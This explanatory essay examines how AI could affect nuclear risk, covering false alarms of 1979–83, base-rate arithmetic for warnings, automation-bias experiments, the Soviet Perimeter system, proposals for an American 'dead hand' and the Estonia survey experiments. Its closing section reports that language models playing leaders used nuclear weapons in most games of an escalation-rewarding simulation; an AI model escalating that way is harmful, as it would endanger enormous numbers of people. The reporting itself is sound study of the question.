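Having many satellites is a good defense against missiles that destroy them one at a time, but a weaker one against a software flaw they all share or an attack on the ground station that receives their data. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon with a nuclear warhead, which could disable many satellites in low orbit at once. Large constellations will probably also serve conventional forces, which would give an enemy more reasons to attack them.

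### Could a third party start a nuclear war?

In a catalytic nuclear war, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear state might do this to the United States and the Soviet Union. It never happened, but *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) argues that AI is making it more plausible. A third party might hack a warning system or spread false information during a crisis, when leaders are overloaded and prone to snap judgments. Johnson thinks attacks on warning systems are probably too difficult for less sophisticated groups today, but expects AI to make them easier.

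In one example from 2016, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was false, and the matter ended there.

The incident shows that a crude fake can fool a senior official, and AI has since made convincing fakes much easier to produce. But ordering a launch is a far more serious step than posting a tweet, and to start a war, a fake would have to survive checks against satellites, radars and intelligence reports, as well as the other country's denials. Johnson's argument is strongest for neighbours with short missile flight times, poor warning systems and little trust in each other.

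A third party may not need AI to provoke a conflict between nuclear powers. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and within three weeks the two countries were firing missiles at each other's air bases.

### What happened near Pakistan's nuclear sites in May 2025?

India began its strikes on 7 May and attacked several Pakistani air bases on 10 May, hours before a ceasefire. Both governments agree that Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi. The base is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. India also struck the air base at Sargodha, where satellite images showed runway damage. The nearby Kirana Hills contain tunnels that outside analysts have long associated with nuclear weapons.

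The dispute is over whether India also hit the hills. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who spoke for the Indian air force, denied it on 12 May. The International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. This disproves rumours of a serious leak, but a missile could strike a hillside, or even a tunnel entrance, without releasing radiation. An independent analyst later identified what looked like an impact mark in satellite images of the hills. Such a mark would not show what India aimed at, or that it damaged anything nuclear.

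Accounts of Pakistan's response conflict as well. On 10 May the Pakistani military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear arsenal. Asif, who was again defence minister, then said no meeting had taken place or was planned. The announcement may have been a deliberate signal to Washington and Delhi, or the result of confusion.

Nur Khan closely resembles Acton's satellite example. It is an important base for conventional operations, so India had an ordinary military reason to attack it, but Pakistan could have seen the attack as a threat to its nuclear command. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a missile approaching the base carried a nuclear warhead. He had political reasons to stress the danger, but if his figure is roughly right, Pakistan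 had no time to consult its leaders before the missile landed.

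## Does AI help or hinder leaders who must judge whether an attack is under way?

American and Russian leaders would have longer to judge a missile warning than Pakistan's military had at Nur Khan, up to about half an hour if the other country launched from its own territory. But warning systems in both countries have produced false alarms. AI could help officers check a warning faster. It is less suited to judging whether an enemy has any reason to attack, which officers need to know as much as the sensor data to interpret an alarm. Experiments suggest that people who have learned to trust an AI adviser may follow it even when the evidence they see contradicts it.

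### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test software simulating an attack had somehow entered the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the president's command plane for nuclear war, without him on board. A military aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when the aide phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Kimball (2019) places these calls in the alarm of 3 June 1980 instead.

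The 1979 alert ended because neither radars nor satellites showed an attack, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts. Officers had doubted the warning from the start because tension with Moscow was low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

In June 1980 a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents apparently caused a false warning of a missile attack. A NORAD computer regularly sent other command posts the number of missiles detected, normally a row of zeros, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The bomber command saw 2 missiles and then 200, and ordered its crews to start their engines. NORAD reported within about three minutes that its sensors showed nothing, yet officers took another half an hour to end the alert. At one point a display showed that 220 missiles had already landed. The fault returned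 on 6 June, after engineers had tried to reproduce it, and some crews started their engines again. According to a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers contained this alarm at a lower level than the first.

In September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Relations were very tense, but the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later explained that he would have expected the United States to open a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radars showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* traces the alarm to sunlight reflected off clouds and notes that people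 still debate how close such incidents came to war.

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, assured Carter in 1980 that "human safeguards" would stop any future false alarm from causing irreversible action. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or the two countries had been in a serious dispute. The half-hour alert of 3 June supports his argument, since the officers followed their procedures and raised the alert level even though they had good sensor data throughout.

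### What AI might do, and what it does now

Few people propose letting AI order a launch. The more likely uses support the people who decide:

- combining data from satellites, radars and other sensors into one picture
- checking a warning for faults, such as a display that contradicts the raw data
- summarising intelligence about what an enemy is doing
- drafting options for leaders
- predicting which parts of the warning system need maintenance

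These uses carry different risks. A bad maintenance forecast may leave a radar out of service for a day, while a bad intelligence summary could convince a president that an attack is coming.

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, thought AI could lower the risk of nuclear war by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. They also feared "creeping automation", in which states add AI to nuclear systems piece by piece without agreed limits. By 2026, neither the benefits nor the dangers had arrived on a large scale. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is mainly adopting it for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, for example on protecting command networks from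 hackers. The two authors also see modest diplomatic progress on keeping humans in control.

AI may still affect nuclear decisions through ordinary intelligence work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces identify targets. With Maven, a unit of twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. An assessment produced this way for a conventional war could also reach a president who is considering whether to use nuclear weapons.

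### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Over 100 million days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of its alarms would therefore signal a real attack.

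In a severe crisis, the daily chance of attack might rise to one in a thousand. The same 100 million days would then contain 100,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 99,000, and still about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would now be right about 91 percent of the time, although nothing about the system has changed. In general,

chance that an alarm is real = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

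where a is the chance of an attack that day, d is the share of attacks the system detects, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The table keeps d at 99 percent.

| Daily chance of attack | False alarm on 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1 day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
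| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Making the estimated likelihood of an attack ten times as high has the same effect as making false alarms ten times as rare. Engineers might need years to improve a system that much, but a single intelligence report about an enemy's plans can change a leader's estimate tenfold in an hour, even if the report is wrong.

The American system actually produced false alarms far more often than once in 27 years. It produced four between November 1979 and June 1980, including a brief one on 28 May, or about one every 50 days. At that rate, an alarm would have meant a real attack only about 5 percent of the time, even in the severe crisis.

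Nobody can measure the daily chance of attack. Estimating it takes a political judgment about what the enemy wants, what it fears, and whether it thinks it could escape retaliation. Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles was partly a judgment of this kind. If a real attack had a 1 percent chance of starting with so few missiles, and a malfunction had a 50 percent chance of showing so few, the small number alone would cut the chance that a crisis alarm was real from 91 percent to about 17 percent.

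AI can help leaders judge whether an attack is under way by gathering evidence of troop movements or missiles leaving their bases. But it has no past nuclear attacks on a nuclear power to learn from, and the enemy's leaders may not yet have decided whether to attack. A single percentage from an AI system could also mislead. If the system reports a 91 percent chance of attack and has already taken the crisis into account, a president who raises that estimate because of the crisis counts the same evidence twice and may end up almost certain.

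### What a second sensor adds

If an independent radar as reliable as the first system also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1 percent to 99 percent in peacetime. If the radar shows nothing when it should have detected any real missiles, the chance in a crisis falls from 91 percent to 9 percent.

Ground radars can't detect missiles until the missiles rise above the horizon, some minutes after satellites detect the launch. A blank radar screen in the first few minutes is therefore weak evidence that no attack is under way. AI can interpret radar data faster once the data arrive, but it can't make the radars detect the missiles earlier.

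Using one AI system to combine all the data could also make the sensors less independent. Suppose the shared software caused one in ten false alarms from the satellites to be matched by a false alarm from the radar. Two alarms in peacetime would then mean about a 9 percent chance of a real attack, instead of 99 percent. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two AI systems with different algorithms and different training data, as it already requires two kinds of sensor. This would protect against a fault in one program, but would do less against misleading data from a sensor that both programs use, such as a satellite that registers sunlight as a rocket.

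### The case for AI in early warning

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that faster recognition of a launch could give leaders more time to think. In 1979 Brzezinski believed the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. If software took two minutes off the analysis, a president with three minutes would have five, which might be enough to wait for radar data.

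Software also doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can compare thousands of signals that a person wouldn't have time to read. During the 1980 alarm, displays at different command posts showed different numbers of missiles, and the officers already knew that the sensors showed none. A program that checked each display against the raw data might have flagged the error in seconds, but that would have shortened the alert only if the procedures had let somebody act on the result.

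Horowitz also thinks many warnings about AI assume that armed forces are strangely careless. He argues that militaries want their weapons to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control of them. That is a fair point about fully automatic warning systems, which few commanders would want. It is less reassuring about accidents, because the Americans who ran the warning system in 1979 also wanted it to work, and it still gave a false alarm of a Soviet attack.

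### Scarce data and confident mistakes

Horowitz points out that an AI system for detecting nuclear attacks would have to be trained on simulated ones. Missile tests and conventional wars provide data on real launches, but not on a large nuclear attack in which the enemy also tries to blind the satellites that detect launches. An enemy that knew how the system worked might hide a launch from it or make it report a false one.

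Testing is difficult too. If a new system runs for 1,000 days without a false alarm, its engineers can be 95 percent confident only that false alarms happen less often than about once in 330 days. At that rate, an alarm in the severe crisis would be right only about a quarter of the time. Testing the software on decades of recorded sensor data helps a great deal with familiar conditions, but before 1983 the Soviet records might have contained nothing like the reflections that caused the false alarm Petrov saw.

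A system may also report high confidence when given unfamiliar data, as did the air force program that misidentified missiles seen from overhead. Horowitz warns that governments that trust such a system might cut the number of watch officers, or that the remaining officers might stop looking for its errors.

AI could also speed up conventional fighting, which could use up the time it saves in a warning centre. Leaders may then fear losing a war before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this fear could push them towards launch on warning or towards giving field commanders advance authority to launch.

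### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. An undergraduate researcher tested for it in 113 people, using a simulation modelled on Petrov's experience. Each participant read about five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, and had one minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

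One group had no AI advice. A second had an AI adviser that gave reasonable assessments in the first four crises, and a third had one that made an obvious mistake in one of those four. In the last crisis the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended striking first. In the group whose adviser had been reliable until then, 31.4 percent launched a strike, compared with 9.1 percent of those who had seen their adviser make a mistake and 8.8 percent of those who had no adviser.

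The groups had only about 35 to 45 people each, so the 31.4 percent represents about 11 people. Two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise. Nobody received the same bad advice from a human expert, so the participants might have followed any adviser that had been right four times. Real officers would take more care over a real launch, but they might have years of good experience with their system, which could make them trust it more than four successes would.

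In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to judge whether aircraft were friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. After most answers, they received advice attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. The advice was wrong about half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

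Across all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, based on a statistical model. Cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when it was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

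This is encouraging evidence that military education can reduce automation bias, but the comparison has weaknesses. The cadets scored 77 percent in practice, against 52 percent for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. A gap remains after statistical adjustment for this difference. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become familiar. Most importantly, they could check the AI's advice against a picture, whereas a president can't directly observe a missile launch in Siberia.

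Real warning systems would also be right far more often than the advisers in this experiment, which could make their operators less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Too little trust in automated systems can also kill people. In the cadet experiment, both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 percent of the trials analysed, although some cadets may simply have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. Depp and Scharre describe the opposite danger with the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators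 in the loop who did not fully understand it.

### Deciding in a hurry

Leaders' own biases affect how they interpret a warning. McDermott (2026) explains in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that overconfident people tend to neglect base rates, the background chance of an event before new evidence arrives. In the example above, such a leader would conclude that an attack was 99 percent likely because the system catches 99 percent of attacks, forgetting that the peacetime figure is 1 percent. Time pressure makes this worse because it favours quick, emotional judgment over slow calculation. People also tend to attribute other people's actions to character and their own to circumstances, so a leader may treat an enemy's defensive alert as proof of hostile plans.

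McDermott also describes the illusion of validity, in which people trust a prediction because the evidence forms a coherent story. In an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, people judged a nuclear war that grew out of a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union to be more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, which is impossible because the second includes the first. A language model could strengthen this illusion by turning a few uncertain reports into a fluent account of an enemy's preparations.

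The usual remedies, such as asking why the warning might be false or assigning an adviser to argue against the majority, take time, and leaders can avoid advice they dislike. In 1980 Carter held decisive meetings on the hostage rescue mission in Iran while his secretary of state, who opposed it, was out of town. McDermott expects authoritarian rulers to be most at risk, because they choose advisers for loyalty and few people can overrule them. Leaders also get no regular practice at judging nuclear attacks, unlike weather forecasters, who become good at predicting rain because they soon learn whether they were right.

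Optimism about a technology can distort judgment long before a crisis. Lin argues in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) that the American armed forces often expect too much of new technology in the short run. In 1961 the US Army's research director told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a nuclear-armed interceptor system. The programme's eventual successor opened a single site in 1975 and closed it within months.

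Lin gives several explanations for such optimism. Military culture rewards a "can-do" attitude, and programme managers who admit to problems may lose their budgets to rivals. People also demand stronger evidence for bad news than for good news. The accuracy figure a president hears for AI used in early warning may therefore have passed through several offices with an interest in making it look good.

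Most of Lin's main examples are well-known disappointments, so they can't show how often optimism is wrong. Lin also accepts that people underestimate technology in the long run. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, satellite navigation receivers weighed eight kilograms and were hard to use, but almost every American military vehicle now depends on satellite navigation. Reasonable distrust of AI today could therefore become a mistake as AI improves, and officers might then ignore warnings that are better than their own judgment.

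### How to present a warning

In an example from Depp and Scharre, software that detects a missile being fuelled could report either "fueling" or "preparing to launch". The first describes what the sensors detected and might lead an analyst to look for more evidence. The second is a conclusion about intent, which could be wrong if the enemy is only running an exercise. Depp and Scharre also ask whether officers should see the raw data behind an AI recommendation, and whether a person should help to analyse the information or step in only when the machine fails. Involving people in the analysis is probably safer, because they are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and noticing its one mistake.

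Training could include AI failures, since one visible AI mistake removed the extra launches in the Petrov simulation. It would have to include true warnings too, or officers might learn to dismiss every alarm. Procedures should also let officers end an alert quickly once independent sensors detect no attack, which did not happen on 3 June 1980.

How much risk a government takes with AI will probably depend on whether it thinks its weapons can survive an attack. Horowitz argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that thinks an attack would destroy its weapons within minutes has more reason to act on an AI warning alone. It is also likely to believe its enemy is tempted to strike, which makes every alarm more convincing.

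## Does automating nuclear retaliation make a threat more believable?

A government that fears losing its leaders or weapons within minutes could go beyond taking advice from AI and let a machine order the retaliation. This might deter an enemy that doubts whether any person would give the order. In experiments, the British public found an automated threat more believable, but members of parliament did not. Automation commits a government to retaliating only if the enemy believes that the system is on and that nobody will stop it, but a system that nobody can stop is extremely dangerous after a false alarm.

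### Why a nuclear threat is hard to believe

When both sides can retaliate, a state that carries out a nuclear threat invites its own destruction. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and one state threatens to fight for a disputed territory that is worth 10 to it. Once the enemy has taken the territory, the state would lose another 100 by launching, to punish a loss of 10. The enemy can work this out in advance, so it may expect no response.

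Threats made for conquest have the same problem. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful beyond self-defence.

One of Schelling's two answers was for a state to bind itself in advance so that it could no longer back down. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve or crash.

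His other answer was the threat that leaves something to chance. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but a climber who moves closer to the edge makes a fatal slip more likely for both. In the example above, a step that creates a 5 percent risk of war means an average loss of only 5 for each side. A state that values the territory at 10 might take that step, and an enemy that values it at less than 5 should give way.

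An automated launch system could work in either way. It commits its owner to retaliating if it is certain to launch, and it also leaves something to chance if it might launch by mistake.

### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union came closest to automatic retaliation with a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. It was meant to let the country retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders before they could give the order.

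Perimeter used command missiles that carried radio transmitters. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, part of a 2001 book edited by Pavel Podvig, the missiles would fly over the Soviet missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes and broadcast the launch order and codes. Missiles in silos could then launch without their crews doing anything. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. A command missile launched from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka. Perimeter entered service in 1985, according to an essay in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, the officer who perfected it.

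The system kept people in the decision. An interview published by Daily Kos (2009) describes three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground near Moscow, who had to check three conditions:

- The leadership had switched the system on.
- All communication with the Kremlin and the military commanders had stopped.
- Seismic and other sensors showed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

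If all three were true, the officers could launch the command missiles. Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom they had to refuse. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) says the degree of autonomy is unknown, but concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

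Soviet engineers also designed a version without the officers, but witnesses disagree about whether the military adopted it. Viktor Surikov said in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that he and his staff had designed sensors to launch the command missiles automatically, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the design on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Nine months earlier, however, Korobushin had told the interviewers that the automatic system existed and that nobody needed to push a button. When asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was not on and was for use only in a crisis.

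*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several other officials also said the automatic trigger was deployed. But General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviet Union had stopped developing such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that Perimeter never operated in automatic mode. The documents are probably better evidence than the officials' memories, and the 2001 book gives a plausible reason for the decision against automatic operation, which is that nobody might have been able to stop the sequence once it had begun.

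### A secret doomsday machine

Perimeter could not deter the United States unless Americans knew about it. According to Podvig, Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode in a crisis and notifying the enemy. That would have been close to Schelling's steering wheel, but it did not win enough support among Soviet leaders.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in *Dr. Strangelove* about keeping the machine secret. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, seems not to have known about Perimeter as late as 2009, although Blair had described it in the *New York Times* 16 years earlier.

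Perimeter may still have made war less likely, despite its secrecy, by reassuring Soviet leaders. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This is a good argument for Perimeter, but it depends on the system's reliability, not on removing people from it.

Perimeter probably still exists. General Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said in an interview quoted by the blog Russian Defense Policy that it was working and had been improved. He added that it could launch only the missiles that survived the enemy's first strike, which might be few.

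### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea made its own threat public. A law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. South Korea had openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war, and with this law the North warned it that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

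"Automatically" could mean that officers with standing orders, rather than a computer, would launch the missiles. No public evidence shows that North Korea has a system like Perimeter. But the law sets a lower threshold than the Soviet conditions did, because it does not require a nuclear explosion, Kim's death, or even a nuclear attack. A severed cable or a conventional strike on a command post might be enough, depending on what is in the secret plan and how frightened the officers are.

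The United States also delegated authority to people. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Delegation allows retaliation after a leader dies without relying on automation, but an enemy may still wonder whether the officer would obey.

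### Should the United States have a dead hand?

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons are leaving the president too little time to respond, and quote a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They consider three other remedies:

- building forces that can better survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways
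- attacking first when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to strike
- placing American missiles close to rivals, so that both sides have an incentive to negotiate

They see serious drawbacks in all three and suggest a fourth, an AI system that detects an attack and selects a response the president has already approved.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes how an automated nuclear retaliation system would work. After an election, the new president would study a range of possible attacks and choose a response to each. If the system detected an attack, it would remind the president of the best-fitting response in manual mode, or carry out that response itself in automatic mode. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree at each step, and a person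 would step in if they disagreed.

The manual mode has advantages, since a president who has thought about the options in peacetime may decide better under pressure. The automatic mode is much riskier than Perimeter because it would respond to a possibly false warning of incoming missiles, whereas the Soviet officers had to wait for nuclear explosions. Lowther and McGiffin say they would not give AI the authority to decide, but a system that identifies which attack is under way and then launches the matching response has most of that authority.

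O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that the new weapons have not changed the balance much. Russia's Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary long-range missile, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon torpedo cannot reach the headquarters of American nuclear forces, which is far inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines do threaten Washington, but they already did during the Cold War.

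O'Brien also doubts that software could understand a nuclear war from the data it would receive. Lowther and McGiffin mention the program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player can always see every piece, while in a war the enemy would feed false data to some sensors and destroy others. Since 2019, AI has become much better at handling ambiguity than O'Brien expected, but better reasoning can't replace the data lost when a satellite is destroyed.

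O'Brien proposes simple alternatives: mobile command posts, backup communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air and so stay aloft longer. Submarine commanders could also carry sealed orders to open if their government is destroyed, as British commanders do. These measures directly address the fear of decapitation. Submarines at sea would survive the attack, so the United States does not need to respond within six minutes. Another article in War on the Rocks objects to dismissing the whole debate as a Hollywood delusion, which is fair, because AI could help with many tasks short of launching weapons.

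### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective when a state uses the threat for conquest. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

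In one version of the scenario, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would make it, and Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order, and the automated version added that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because, unlike the United States, Britain, France and China, it has not publicly committed to human control.

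They ran the experiment three times, twice in surveys of the public and once with members of parliament (MPs). Each person in the public surveys read only one version. The MPs read both, in random order, because there were too few to divide into groups. The second public survey dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, so its two versions differed less.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
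|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher with automation | higher | about 39% in both versions |
| Support for intervening | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

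In the first survey, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed intervening, compared with 10.9 percent of the others, but between 42 and 47 percent of each group supported intervening. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the effects "meaningful but modest".

*Out of the Loop* also predicted that automation would hurt Russia politically. But compared with an ordinary nuclear threat, an automated one did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. Most people already felt highly threatened, which left little room for an increase. The automated threat did have all three effects when compared with a vague threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons.

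The MPs thought a nuclear strike equally likely in both versions, but were less willing to intervene against the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate for a new technology, and so more worried about the worst outcome. This explanation works only if the MPs disliked the uncertainty itself, because someone who cared only about the average risk would treat a firm estimate of 39 percent the same as an even chance that the true risk is 19 or 59 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that backing down from an unprecedented machine would be easier for an MP to defend politically than backing down from another of Putin's threats.

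A nine-point difference is also only about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. Since the MPs saw both versions, some may have guessed what the researchers were testing. MPs answering a survey can't consult allies and don't have Estonians asking them for help, and few of them would take part in the real decision. The experiments are good evidence that automation affects first reactions, but weak evidence that a government would abandon an ally.

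The public's answers also raise a problem for the theory. The target of a threat has reason to give in only if doing so makes a nuclear strike less likely. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a strike by 12.3 points if NATO intervened, but it also raised the perceived chance of an accidental strike by just over 13 points if NATO did not intervene. Holding back would therefore reduce NATO's risk by about as much as it would under an ordinary threat. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might encourage the target to back down, but that makes sense only if Russia would then switch the system off.

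### Would the enemy believe that the system was on?

The scenario told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, so they did not have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing, as a real government would. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that Russia would not share the system's code, for fear of revealing a weakness, and that a state might get the same benefit by pretending to have such a system. Leaders also dislike giving up control, as the Soviet decision shows.

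The enemy does not need to be certain, however. Let q be the chance, in the enemy's view, that the system is on and nobody will stop it, and h the chance that leaders would otherwise launch themselves. If the system works, then

chance of a launch = q + (1 − q) × h

If h is 10 percent, as it might be in a dispute over territory, a q of 20 percent raises the chance of a launch to 28 percent. If h is 90 percent, as it might be after a nuclear attack that left the leaders alive, the same q raises it only to 92 percent. Automation therefore adds most to the least believable threats, which is why it might tempt an aggressor. But q is likely to be lowest for those threats, because few leaders would risk their country's survival on a computer to gain a province.

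An off switch would make the threat less believable, because NATO might intervene and expect Putin to cancel the launch. Without one, a false alarm could destroy Russia too. The United States had about one false alarm every 50 days in 1979–80. At that rate, a system left on for a 30-day crisis would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one. Officers who caught 99 out of 100 false alarms would cut the chance of a mistaken launch to about 0.6 percent. Good software might also catch most of them, but if it missed one, the owner could not cancel the launch.

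### Retaliation and conquest

The danger depends heavily on what the system responds to. Perimeter required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leadership, and very few things other than a nuclear attack could cause both. An enemy can avoid setting off such a system by not launching a nuclear attack. Still, a RAND analysis lists a false indication of attack from Dead Hand among three routes to an unintended nuclear war.

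Guaranteed retaliation can also make a first strike much less attractive. Suppose an attacker believes that killing the enemy's leaders gives it a 60 percent chance of preventing retaliation, and a system like Perimeter cuts this to 10 percent. Under Tan's condition for a first strike, with damage from retaliation set at 100 and an attack cost of 1, the gain needed to justify the attack rises from about 68 to 910. Submarines with sealed orders could have the same effect, as could a version of Perimeter that keeps its human officers.

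A threat used to support conquest has to be triggered by much more ordinary events. In the Estonia scenario, the triggers are a missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, in a region where NATO aircraft fly every week. A radar error or one pilot's mistake could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. NATO could not avoid this danger just by staying at peace, because Russia would have created it by invading.

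A fixed rule also leaves gaps. NATO could send ground troops, or use artillery and small drones, without meeting the conditions in Putin's threat. Russia could close these gaps by adding more triggers, but each one would add another way for the machine to launch by mistake.

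## How do AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

Researchers have also had language models, AI systems trained on text, play the role of a leader. The models used nuclear weapons in most games of a simulation that rewarded whichever side escalated further. In another test, models advised a government on one decision at a time and recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took part in both tests, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap.

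### How a simulation works

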